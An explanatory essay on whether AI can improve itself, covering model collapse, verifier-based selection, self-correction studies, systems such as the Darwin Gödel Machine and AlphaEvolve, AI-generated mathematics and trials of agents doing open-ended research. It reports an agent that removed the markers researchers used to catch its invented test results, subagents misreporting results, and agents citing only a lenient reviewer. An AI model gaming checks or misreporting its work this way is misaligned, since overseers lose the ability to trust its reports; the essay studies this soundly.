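The lack of continual learning is a better candidate for X, because anyone can observe its effects. Whether it would stop recursive self-improvement depends on whether a single model has to learn or the series of models can do so instead. Each language model stops learning when it is released, but its developers train the next one on newer text, problems and records of use. The series can therefore learn even if no single model does, much as a species adapts although each animal keeps the genes it was born with.

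Learning this way is slow. If a laboratory starts a new training run every four months and each run takes two, a lesson from a random day waits two months on average for the next run and another two for the model to be ready. Until then, agents have to rely on notes and can keep repeating mistakes that notes cannot capture. Four months is still much less than it takes to train a new human researcher, and once a lesson is in the weights, every copy of the model has it. Sutton considers copying one of the great advantages of digital minds. He told Patel that every child has to learn about the world from the beginning, whereas an AI could do it once and pass the result on.

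So continual learning would speed up the process and make each agent better to work with, but improvement from one model to the next can begin without it and may even produce it. A frozen model does not have to learn continually to help invent an algorithm that does, just as Sutton did not have to be good at Go to influence AlphaZero. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel said he expected language models to reach human-level general intelligence first, and the systems they then build to follow "Richard's vision".

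Self-improvement in the strict sense requires more, because people now decide what each new model should learn from the last. Javed asks who would produce the training data if all the engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic went on holiday. An animal learns from its experience without anyone selecting what reaches its brain. Letting agents add whatever they like to the common store would remove the engineers from the process, but Sutton warned Patel that "you can lose your mind this way", since a mind that takes in what its copies have learned could also take in something that corrupts it.

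## What a model can gain from its own outputs

The simplest way to take engineers out of training would be to train each new model on text that the last one wrote. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls this a "self-consuming" loop, in which models can get worse from one generation to the next. Loops that work add a stage in which a verifier or some other rule selects among candidates the model generates, such as solutions or pieces of code. A program then retrains the model on the selected candidates, or rewrites something the model uses, such as its instructions, and the process repeats. Yang and colleagues hope that the model itself will eventually run every stage, including evaluating its own progress.

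### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

A bell curve has only two adjustable numbers, its mean and its variance, so it is easy to see what happens when nothing selects. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) describes the usual procedure: fit a model to some data, generate new data from the model, fit the next model to that, and so on. Suppose each generation consists of 100 samples. Maximum likelihood, the principle behind pretraining too, picks the curve that makes the samples most probable. The variance of that curve is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so on average

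new variance = (1 − 1/100) × old variance.

The expected variance shrinks by 1% a generation, so after 100 generations it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its original value. A few runs with unusually high variance pull up this average, and the median run keeps only about 13%. The mean also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation. The final curve is too narrow and off-center, even though every fit was the best possible one for its data. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when estimating the variance, as statisticians often do, keeps the expected variance constant, but the median run still loses nearly two thirds of its variance.

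*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) derives the same rate of loss for separate items such as words. Diversity here is the chance that two random draws differ. If each generation copies the word frequencies in a sample of N words, this chance falls on average by 1/N of its value per generation. Rare words disappear first. A word with a probability of one in a thousand has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000, and once absent, it cannot reappear in later generations.

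In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that something similar happens to language models. They trained a small model, Meta's OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text to replace them, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Rare content disappeared and errors built up. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Researchers call this degradation model collapse, and many people took it to mean that AI would ruin itself once its own writing filled the web.

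### Keeping the real data

Both examples discard the real data after the first generation. If every bell curve is instead fitted to the original 100 real samples plus 100 new ones, the expected variance settles at about 99.7% of the variance of the real samples. Another 2024 paper, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, made the same comparison for linear regression, a simple statistical model. The error grew in proportion to the number of generations when each generation's data replaced the last, but never exceeded π²/6 (about 1.6) times the first generation's error when the data accumulated.

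The share of real data can shrink toward zero without preventing a model from converging to the true distribution, provided it shrinks slowly enough. In a model that Zenil and colleagues analyse, each generation is a mixture of the true distribution, with weight α, and the previous generation's output, so each round multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α. The error falls to zero if α follows the sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but never falls below half its original value if α shrinks faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. This calculation ignores sampling noise, which also has to shrink fast enough for the error to reach zero.

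*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, however, warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. Researchers disagree partly because they use "collapse" to mean both a complete loss of variety and smaller gains from adding more data. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) attributes stability to the quality of the first model, the proportion of real data that remains and how the amount of training data changes. Developers control all three, so they can manage the risk of collapse. But real data only keeps models from getting worse, and they need something else to become better than that data.

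### The information argument

Zenil and colleagues explain why copying cannot provide it. If a new model R trains on the output of an old model Q, its average loss is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

where H(Q) is the unpredictability of the old model's output and D(Q‖R) measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the old one's. Training can change only the second term, which is never negative and is zero when R equals Q. The best possible student is therefore an exact copy of its teacher. Any other outcome is a mistake by the standard of the training itself, and there is no reason to expect such mistakes to be improvements.

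They also cite a theorem from information theory, the data-processing inequality. Let M be some unknown fact about the world, D everything a system has observed, and Y anything it computes from D. Then

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D)

where I measures, in bits, how much one thing reveals about another. For example, no software can recover a number plate from a photograph that did not record it. A model's outputs come from its weights, and its weights come from its training data, so however long it talks to itself, it cannot learn facts about the world that the data did not contain.

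That is correct, but it limits self-improvement less than it seems to. Suppose a ball is in one of eight closed boxes. The boxes contain three bits of information about where it is, and someone who opens four of them learns two bits on average. Opening more boxes can give the person more of this information without changing how much the boxes contain. Zenil and colleagues use a similar example and agree that more computation can expose useful consequences of data a system already has.

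Mathematics consists almost entirely of consequences of its axioms. A proof adds no information beyond the axioms, but finding one can take centuries. A proof checker identifies the successful attempts, and training on those can make later proofs easier to find. AlphaZero improved in a similar way by searching through possible moves and learning from the results, using the rules of Go to determine who had won. Experiments can do more than a checker or a search because they provide new data. The result of a training run may depend on facts that no text records, so it can give a model information that the model could not have derived from what it already had.

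Zenil and colleagues accept all of these as ways to avoid the problem, even when people contribute no data. They argue against a loop in which the same model writes the training data and judges the results. They say that self-improvement also needs "symbolic model synthesis", but define this broadly enough to include any system that builds programs or equations and tests them against something independent, so a language model could qualify. The claim in their subtitle that self-improvement is "not near" without this ability is much weaker than it sounds, because coding agents already write programs, run them and revise them when they fail.

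Their own experiment compared three versions of a loop in which a program had to work out which of several thousand rules had generated a sequence of ones and zeros, starting from eight digits. In the first version, the program added its own predictions to the evidence for 14 rounds. It always agreed perfectly with this evidence, but its accuracy on the rest of the sequence stayed at 53.8%, barely better than guessing. Accuracy reached 99.0% when the program instead received one true digit in each round, and 100% when it could choose which digit to see. But all three versions looked equally successful by the program's own measure, which was agreement with the evidence it had accepted.

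The remaining worry is that a system that writes its own tests may make them easier to pass. The rules of Go never change, but a system meant to get better at everything will eventually need new tests. Zenil and colleagues think that keeping the tests rigorous may become harder than generating ideas, though they do not claim it is impossible.

### Selection when checking is easier than generating

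Factoring 8,633 takes some searching, but checking that 89 × 97 equals 8,633 is quick. Researchers call this difference in difficulty a generation-verification gap. It allows a model to learn from its own outputs, because a verifier may recognise a right answer that it could not have produced.

How much a round of selection helps depends on two numbers. Let t be the proportion of right answers that the verifier accepts and f the proportion of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

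odds of being right after selection = odds before × t/f.

Suppose a model is right 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4), and its verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Selection multiplies the odds by nine, so 69% of the accepted answers are right. If the model then learns to produce right and wrong answers in that proportion, a second round of selection raises the share to 95%. A verifier that accepts right and wrong answers equally often doesn't improve accuracy, however many rounds there are.

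This assumes that the verifier's mistakes are random. Suppose instead that it always accepts one kind of wrong answer, which makes up a tenth of all wrong answers, and rejects the rest. Accuracy still reaches 69% after the first round, but every remaining wrong answer is now of the kind that the verifier accepts. In the second round, it accepts all of those and still rejects a tenth of the right answers, so accuracy slips to 67%. Accuracy can therefore rise sharply at first and then level off or fall, even if the verifier stays the same.

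Such blind spots are more likely when a model judges its own work. Zenil and colleagues had 26 open models predict simple digit sequences and compared their errors. The errors were more strongly correlated within a family of models (0.47) than between families (0.29). The researchers call this finding exploratory, but it suggests that a laboratory should be careful about letting one Claude model grade another's work.

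Selection often works well in practice. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites evidence that the verified part of a synthetic dataset can be much better for training than the whole dataset, and in some settings better than the full set of human-written examples. But selection can also do harm. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies verifiers that compare synthetic data with a small, unrepresentative set of real data, such as the records of one hospital that cannot see other hospitals' records. These verifiers discard cases that are rare locally but important elsewhere, which speeds up collapse. A verifier of research ideas could cause a similar loss if it favored ideas that resemble published work.

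### Correction without outside help

The hardest case is a model that has to find its own mistakes with no outside check. Self-Refine, a method from 2023, has a model write an answer, criticise it and revise it. It improved results on a range of tasks, but the gains levelled off after a few rounds, as Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) point out in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. Later in 2023, Huang and colleagues asked models to review their answers to reasoning problems without telling them which ones were wrong. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89% after two. Huang and colleagues argued that some earlier successes had depended on using the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising.

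These models had no special training in self-correction. In 2024 Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train a Gemini model to improve on its first attempt. Before this training, its second attempts at a set of mathematics problems were about 11 percentage points less accurate than its first attempts. Afterwards they were about four points more accurate. Reasoning models now often check their work in the chain of thought. So a model can correct itself without help while answering a question, but it usually learns to do this through training with a verifier.

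Zhang and colleagues still describe self-evaluation in current models as unreliable and cite a 2025 study in which flawed reflection reinforced a model's mistakes. But much of their evidence is from 2025 or earlier.

A newer paper from a group at Alibaba, *Recursa* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, November 2026), describes a system that learns the work of an invented law firm with 9,288 files. In the first stage, a model reads the files, sets itself practice tasks, judges its own attempts and writes instructions for later use. These instructions reduced the number of steps and the amount of text needed per task by a fifth to a quarter, but hardly changed accuracy on 100 test tasks. The share of answers that met every requirement rose from 30% to 33% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and fell from 35% to 34% for Qwen3.8-Flash. Large gains came only in the next stage, when the models practised on tasks with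 outside feedback.

### Working systems and their fixed parts

Many systems now improve themselves by running such a loop. Zhang and colleagues classify them by what changes: the prompt, stored notes and skills, the model's weights, or the code around the model.

STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022, changes the model's weights. The model writes out its reasoning for each question in a training set, and the program keeps the reasoning that led to the right answer. If the model gets a question wrong, the program gives it the answer, and the model tries to write reasoning that leads there. The program then trains the original model on everything it has kept and repeats the cycle. On a test of everyday knowledge, this raised the accuracy of a model with six billion weights from about 37% to 72.5%, roughly the score of a fine-tuned GPT-3 about thirty times as large. The questions,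 answers and training method stay fixed, and the gains level off once the model has learned what it can from those questions. The test has only five options per question, so a fifth of random guesses pass the check, however bad the reasoning behind them.

Absolute Zero, from 2025, also replaces the human-written questions by having one model both write small programming puzzles and solve them. Python runs the code to check the answers. The reward for writing a puzzle is 1 − s, where s is the proportion of attempts in which the model solves it, but a puzzle it never solves earns nothing. A puzzle it solves in two of eight attempts therefore earns 0.75. This encourages the model to write puzzles that it can solve only occasionally. The method raised the average score of a seven-billion-weight Qwen coding model on standard mathematics and programming tests by about ten percentage points. Larger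 models gained more than smaller ones. People still chose the types of puzzle and the training method, and the system can practise only on tasks whose answers can be checked by running a program.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, changes the agent's own code but not the language model. An agent proposes a change to its tools or way of working, the changed version attempts a set of real programming tasks, and an archive keeps the working versions so that later changes can build on any of them. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on part of SWE-bench, a collection of software bugs to fix. Since the agent is a coding program, getting better at coding should help it rewrite itself. Progress was slower when an unchanging agent did all the rewriting. This is direct but small-scale evidence that the agent got better at making improvements, which was Yudkowsky's test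 of strong self-improvement.

However, the underlying model, the archive's rules and the tasks all stayed the same, so even perfect tools could improve the agent only as far as that model allowed. When the researchers asked for an agent that would stop inventing the results of tests it had not run, one version cheated by removing the markers they used to detect this.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves existing programs that people want improved. Gemini models propose changes to a piece of code, a scoring program written by people runs each version, and the most promising versions become the starting point for more changes. AlphaEvolve sped up an important routine used in training Gemini by 23%, which shortened Gemini's training time by 1%. It also found a better way to schedule work, which recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.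 Faster training helps Google build the next Gemini, so AlphaEvolve contributes to the development of the models it uses. But it would take 69 successive reductions of 1% to halve the training time, and each search ends when nobody can find a faster version of that program. Gemini's weights do not change during the search, and AlphaEvolve works only on problems that a program can score.

Recursa changes less than any of these, since it edits only the instructions, skills and notes that a model reads. In its second stage, learners divide 150 training tasks by topic, study what went wrong, edit the instructions and keep the edits that pass further trials. Another model, Qwen3.8-Max, marks every answer against the benchmark's criteria. One test task asked for the firm's latest signed merger with a "no-shop" clause, which stops a seller from looking for other buyers. Before learning, the Qwen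 model answering the task accepted only clauses headed "no-shop". Afterwards, it also searched for "Exclusivity" and "No Solicitation", judged each clause by what it prohibited, and found a more recent deal.

The table shows the percentage of tasks on which an answer met every criterion.

| Stage | DeepSeek, training tasks | DeepSeek, test tasks | Qwen, training tasks | Qwen, test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
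| No learning | 32.0 | 30 | 35.3 | 35 |
| Practice without marking | 34.7 | 33 | 37.3 | 34 |
| Round 1 | 51.3 | 48 | 47.3 | 46 |
| Round 2 | 48.7 | 55 | 44.0 | 43 |
| Round 3 | 47.3 | 43 | 42.0 | 46 |
| Round 4 | 52.0 | 52 | 37.3 | 39 |
| Round 5 | 54.0 | 48 | 41.3 | 40 |

Zhu and colleagues report that DeepSeek improved from 30% to 55%, but 55% is the best of five rounds. Selecting the round by training score would have picked the fifth, which scored 48% on the test. A score on 100 tasks has a standard deviation of about five percentage points, so DeepSeek made one large gain in the first round and no clear improvement afterwards. Qwen's later rounds look worse than its first. The model uses its notes both to answer and to study its failures, so better notes should have made it a better learner. The scores show no sign of this.

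In all five systems, people supply the means of checking, and the loop does not change it. Some newer designs try to change that. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues mention, the evaluators develop along with the agents but stay fixed for a period at a time, so that the criteria the agents must meet don't change constantly. Zhang and colleagues think that no deployed system has yet convincingly improved its own ability to improve.

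### The introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues suspect that these loops level off partly because the systems know too little about themselves. They take the idea from John von Neumann, who thought that a machine below a critical level of complexity could build only machines simpler than itself, while one above that level could build machines as complex as itself or more so. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that self-improvement has a similar threshold, which a system crosses when it can simulate its own operation and use the result to change itself. They call this ability introspection, and it does not require consciousness.

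Their formal setting is ordinary computer programs. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved that for any computable way f of turning one program into another, there is a program e that behaves exactly like f(e). In effect, a program can have access to its own code. A simple case is a program that prints its own text without reading it from a file. Zhang and colleagues choose an f that simulates a program for at most T steps, evaluates the simulation with V and changes the code with M. Kleene's theorem then guarantees a program ω that behaves like

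M(V(simulation of ω for T steps)).

Running ω therefore produces a revised version of ω, which can revise itself in turn.

They prove that a program of this type can turn itself into any other program in a finite number of steps. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change and a modifier that works through all possible texts in order. It therefore shows that the program can reach every improvement, but not that it can tell which of its changes are improvements. They also prove that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible change, whether it is an improvement. Human programmers face the same limit and manage by testing their changes.

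They also show that, with a suitable V and M, such a program is equivalent to the Gödel machine, a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that changes its code only after proving that the change is worthwhile. Each change it makes is the best available if its axioms are consistent and its goal is precisely defined. Almost no changes to real AI systems come with such a proof. A program that can rewrite all of its code can also rewrite any safety rule in it, so a rule that has to hold must be enforced from outside the program.

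The theorem closest to the threshold shows that a program that can make any chosen change to any part of its code must contain a full description of itself. The theorem applies only if nothing outside the program supplies that code. It is still a conjecture that the threshold is a condition for sustained self-improvement.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that applying any of this to language models takes further assumptions. They describe current models as "quasi-introspective", with partial and unreliable knowledge of themselves. The evidence they review is mixed. In one study, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, which suggests some inside knowledge. Another study, of 21 models, found no such advantage when models judged whether sentences were grammatical. A model's weights are also far too large to fit in its prompt, so it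 cannot read them directly. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the threshold is sharp or gradual.

More seriously, the theorem excludes the case that matters most in practice. In a laboratory, the weights and training code are files, and an agent with permission can copy, test and retrain them without containing a description of them. Zhang and colleagues would not call such a system autonomous, because it depends on outside support. But this condition is stricter than needing no human work, since a computer can supply the files.

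Building a successor does not require an agent to rewrite itself. Human researchers have built better and better AI models without a full description of their own brains. An agent that designs a new network and trains it from scratch needs to know a lot about networks and training, but it does not need to simulate itself. Knowing where it tends to go wrong would help, as it does for any researcher, but its skill at AI research matters far more for designing a better network.

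## How well the models do original research

A model's skill at research is easier to measure when software can check the results. In mathematics software can do much of the checking, because it can verify every step of a proof written in a programming language called Lean. Most AI research has no such checker, so people have to judge whether a question was worth asking and whether the experiments answer it. During 2026 language models solved many open problems in mathematics, but when agents tried to write original papers about AI, experts rejected the papers.

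### Sixty-eight open problems

In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrongly announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found existing solutions in the published literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues the problems, explained that "open" on his site only means that he doesn't know of a solution, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

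Many Erdős problems are obscure, and some turn out to be easy, so Epoch AI asked Bloom to choose the unsolved ones he considered most significant and difficult. He picked 68 of the 652 on his site. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes how five models did on them in September 2026. Each model had one attempt per problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time, and had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean. The models had mathematical software and an offline collection of papers, but no internet access.

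A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets, which raised its total to five. By that point Epoch AI had spent over $220,000, about eleven times the cost of the original run. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four attempts, but its 172 attempts at the other problems all failed.

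Having to write the proof in Lean makes the task harder. An OpenAI model's solution to a different Erdős problem took 18 pages of ordinary mathematical prose. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem the proof relied on. A model could therefore find a proof but reach its spending limit before finishing the Lean code.

By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

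### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model and grouped them into 372 families of related results. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro.

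OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough. OpenAI has also not released the list of problems the model failed to solve, so dividing 372 by 4,000, which gives about 9%, does not give a success rate.

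At first, 127 of the 372 results came with Lean code. By late November, about 42% of the main results had it, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one had a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript. It also said it had revised 14 others. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error.

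Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs without Lean code may contain serious errors. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Some of the writing is very poor. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them to him.

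Lean code does not guarantee that the accompanying paper is right either. In September OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. OpenAI published the proof both as a paper and as Lean code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, showed that the two do not match. The code often places stronger conditions on the functions involved than the paper does, so in places it proves a weaker statement. Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

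On 26 October OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption that the time needed to solve a standard kind of logic problem grows exponentially with the problem's size. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains that here too the Lean code proves slightly less than the paper, though still enough to refute the hypothesis. Two of the computer scientists who formulated the hypothesis are helping to examine the proof, but Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that they do not want their involvement treated as certification. OpenAI is withholding a 1,147-page proof about another Millennium Prize problem while a committee of physicists decides what to do with it, so outsiders cannot assess that claim.

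These disputes are mostly about how much of the work is correct, readable and properly credited. Even if much of it turned out to be wrong, the rest would still be far more than any model could do in 2025.

### New proofs from old ideas

Every proof, whether by a person or a model, combines axioms and rules of inference that mathematicians already accept. As the mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American, "Nothing in math is totally without precedent." Some sceptics would accept all these proofs but say that the models only recombined what people had already written. They would be right in one sense, but because the same is true of people's proofs, this doesn't show what models cannot do.

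There is some evidence for the claim that models can only finish work that people have nearly completed. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results and said that the main problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), two mathematicians working on the Navier–Stokes problem also alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denies.

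The best evidence against the claim is a model's result on the Erdős problem whose Lean proof took 1.2 million lines. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found an infinite family of arrangements with substantially more such pairs, and OpenAI reported that outside mathematicians had checked the proof. Quanta Magazine describes the result as influential because people used related techniques to solve other important problems within a few days. A model that could only finish other people's work would be unlikely to overturn a long-held belief and give mathematicians something to build on.

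In both this result and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, if it holds up, the model reached a conclusion that most experts did not expect. This is some evidence against the worry that models do worst when the truth is surprising. However, a model that can check its proofs can succeed even if most of its attempts are wrong, and OpenAI has not said how often this one failed. A bias toward expected answers would do more damage in research where there is no way to catch mistakes.

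### Two research questions without an answer key

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents using what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, then asked some of the paper's own authors to review the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

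Earlier projects sent AI-written papers to anonymous reviewers, who accepted a few. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence because a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. A developer who submits twenty papers, each with a 10% chance of acceptance, has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. Conference reviewing is also inconsistent. In experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

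The two questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas a language model can adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect distribution shift, a change in the kind of data a model receives, in a model that makes predictions from tables of data.

Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days as an agent. It had $3,000 of API credit to pay for its own use, more credit to run experiments on GPUs, and full access to the web. It could delegate work to subagents, which were copies of itself, and send drafts to several AI reviewers. People intervened three times, to fix a software bug, extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and ask for more readable papers.

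The human reviewers rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas | Distribution shift |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, and originality received the highest mark in the table, so a lack of initial ideas does not explain these scores. The agents also surveyed the literature and did all the engineering, which included repairing rented machines that kept crashing and running hundreds of experiments, although most of the colleagues Kirgis et al. had surveyed beforehand expected them to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The researchers found no sign that the agents had faked results to make their papers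 more convincing. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case.

The agents ran into trouble when they had to decide what their results meant. The agent studying personas had planned to explore for 42 hours and compare three methods. It tried one, saw some positive results, and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, after small tests, mostly on data it had artificially altered. It then wrote a paper arguing that signals from inside the model could not help detect a shift. Viet Nguyen, one of the human reviewers, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

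The agents also made poor use of criticism. Each could ask a subagent that saw only the paper to review it, and over fifteen rounds of revision this reviewer never recommended acceptance. The AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, including that one agent had hand-picked the traits it studied. A good researcher might have redesigned the experiment, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims, which made the papers more accurate but less interesting. One outside AI reviewer was more lenient than the others, and both agents cited its favorable verdict in their final reports.

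Both agents had spent less than half of their API credit and could have started again by giving a fresh subagent the original question without telling it about the failed attempts, but neither did. One declared its work finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. Both agents also lost track of their instructions as the days went by. Both papers broke the nine-page limit, and one agent never used the best AI reviewer, even though it had a prepaid credit for it.

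To check whether the software around Claude was to blame, the researchers repeated the study of distribution shift with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This agent had the opposite problem with money. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. It made better use of real data, but its experiments were still too small, and it found nothing new of importance.

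One part of the study comes particularly close to self-improvement. After some early trials, the researchers gave the logs to Claude Fable 5 and asked it to improve the software that ran the agents. Fable was supposed to correct the agents' mistake of relying on too little evidence, but it made the same mistake itself. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none seemed to fix the main problems.

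### How much two rejections can show

Two cases are very little evidence of how often agents would fail. Before the experiment, twelve collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance that an agent would write an acceptable paper. If that estimate was correct and the two attempts were independent, the chance of both failing was 0.7², or 49%. Even if agents succeeded 78% of the time, both attempts would fail about 5% of the time.

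The study is more informative about why the agents failed, because the researchers read the logs and found similar mistakes in all five runs, including two early trials. But it has other limits. The reviewers knew AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the project's leading researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, as they acknowledge in their paper. The team also required each agent to submit a paper, which may have encouraged it to present a failed project as a negative finding.

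Nobody tested what a skilled person could do in six days. The original authors had worked for months and used much more computing power. Kirgis and colleagues reply that they asked only one question from each paper and set the computing budgets with the authors' advice, and that the agents left much of their money unspent. This is a good answer to the objection that the agents had too few resources, but it does not show that a person would have done better in the same time.

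### The companies' own measurements

Other evidence is more favorable to the models, and much of it comes from the companies that make them. Anthropic's evidence includes the large speed-ups in its test with training code and the work of its automated alignment researchers, a group of agents that worked in parallel on better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Kirgis and colleagues list the alignment work among the experiments in which agents have outperformed human experts. In both cases, people had chosen the problem and a program scored the results, so the agents always had feedback on whether an idea had worked.

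Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its everyday research Claude "leads". It reports that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The measure covers a much wider range of work than a benchmark does, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work. Each task also started from a prompt, so the figure does not measure whether Claude would have chosen the right task.

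OpenAI likewise relied on its own measurements when it announced its "research intern" in September. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours. If the system succeeded in 80% of such tasks, it would have completed fewer than 40% without help. OpenAI also said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks, though Kirgis and colleagues point out that GPT-5.6 Sol's 81-page system card omits this.

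These figures are compatible with the two rejected papers. An agent can save a researcher a lot of time if the researcher notices when the agent is on the wrong track, but nobody did this in the shadow evaluations.

### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tries to put many kinds of task on one scale. It measures how long skilled people take to do each task, then has a model attempt the same tasks. The model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. A simple curve for estimating it is

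P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and β is 1, the model should complete 80% of tasks that take a person four hours and 20% of those that take 64 hours. The horizon refers to how long a person needs, and the model itself may finish much sooner.

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, at about one hour. By May 2026, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours. METR warns that measurements beyond 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because it needs enough long tasks to find the length at which a model fails about half the time. If only five tasks were that long and a model completed three, a different result on one of them would change its success rate from 60% to 40% or 80%. The newest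 models' horizons may be much longer than 16 hours, but METR cannot measure how much longer with these tasks.

More long tasks would fix this problem, but the horizon would still not measure research judgement. METR needs tasks with clear instructions and a definite standard of success so that it can time people and score a model's attempts consistently. A horizon of 16 hours therefore describes work that someone has already specified well. It doesn't mean that a model can replace a researcher for two working days, because the researcher may spend part of that time deciding what to do.

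The shadow evaluations were both long and open-ended, but their length probably doesn't explain the failures, because the agents settled on their approaches within the first five to fourteen hours. After that, they mostly did engineering, and did it well for several days.

### What people still supply

As of late 2026, people still choose most of the problems. OpenAI selected the questions for its mathematical model, Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents a research question, and OpenAI says that people set its research priorities. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that often the only obstacle to a result is asking the right question. After OpenAI announced its results in August, users reportedly got two existing models to prove one of them in an ordinary chat. The users already knew that AI could solve the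 problem, which is a valuable hint.

Models may be starting to pose their own research questions. Some of the questions in OpenAI's October manuscripts were so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that several mathematicians suspect the model posed them itself. OpenAI did not respond when Scientific American asked, according to Infobae. But producing questions is easier than knowing which ones matter, and Buzzard found that fewer than a quarter of the manuscripts he looked at were relevant.

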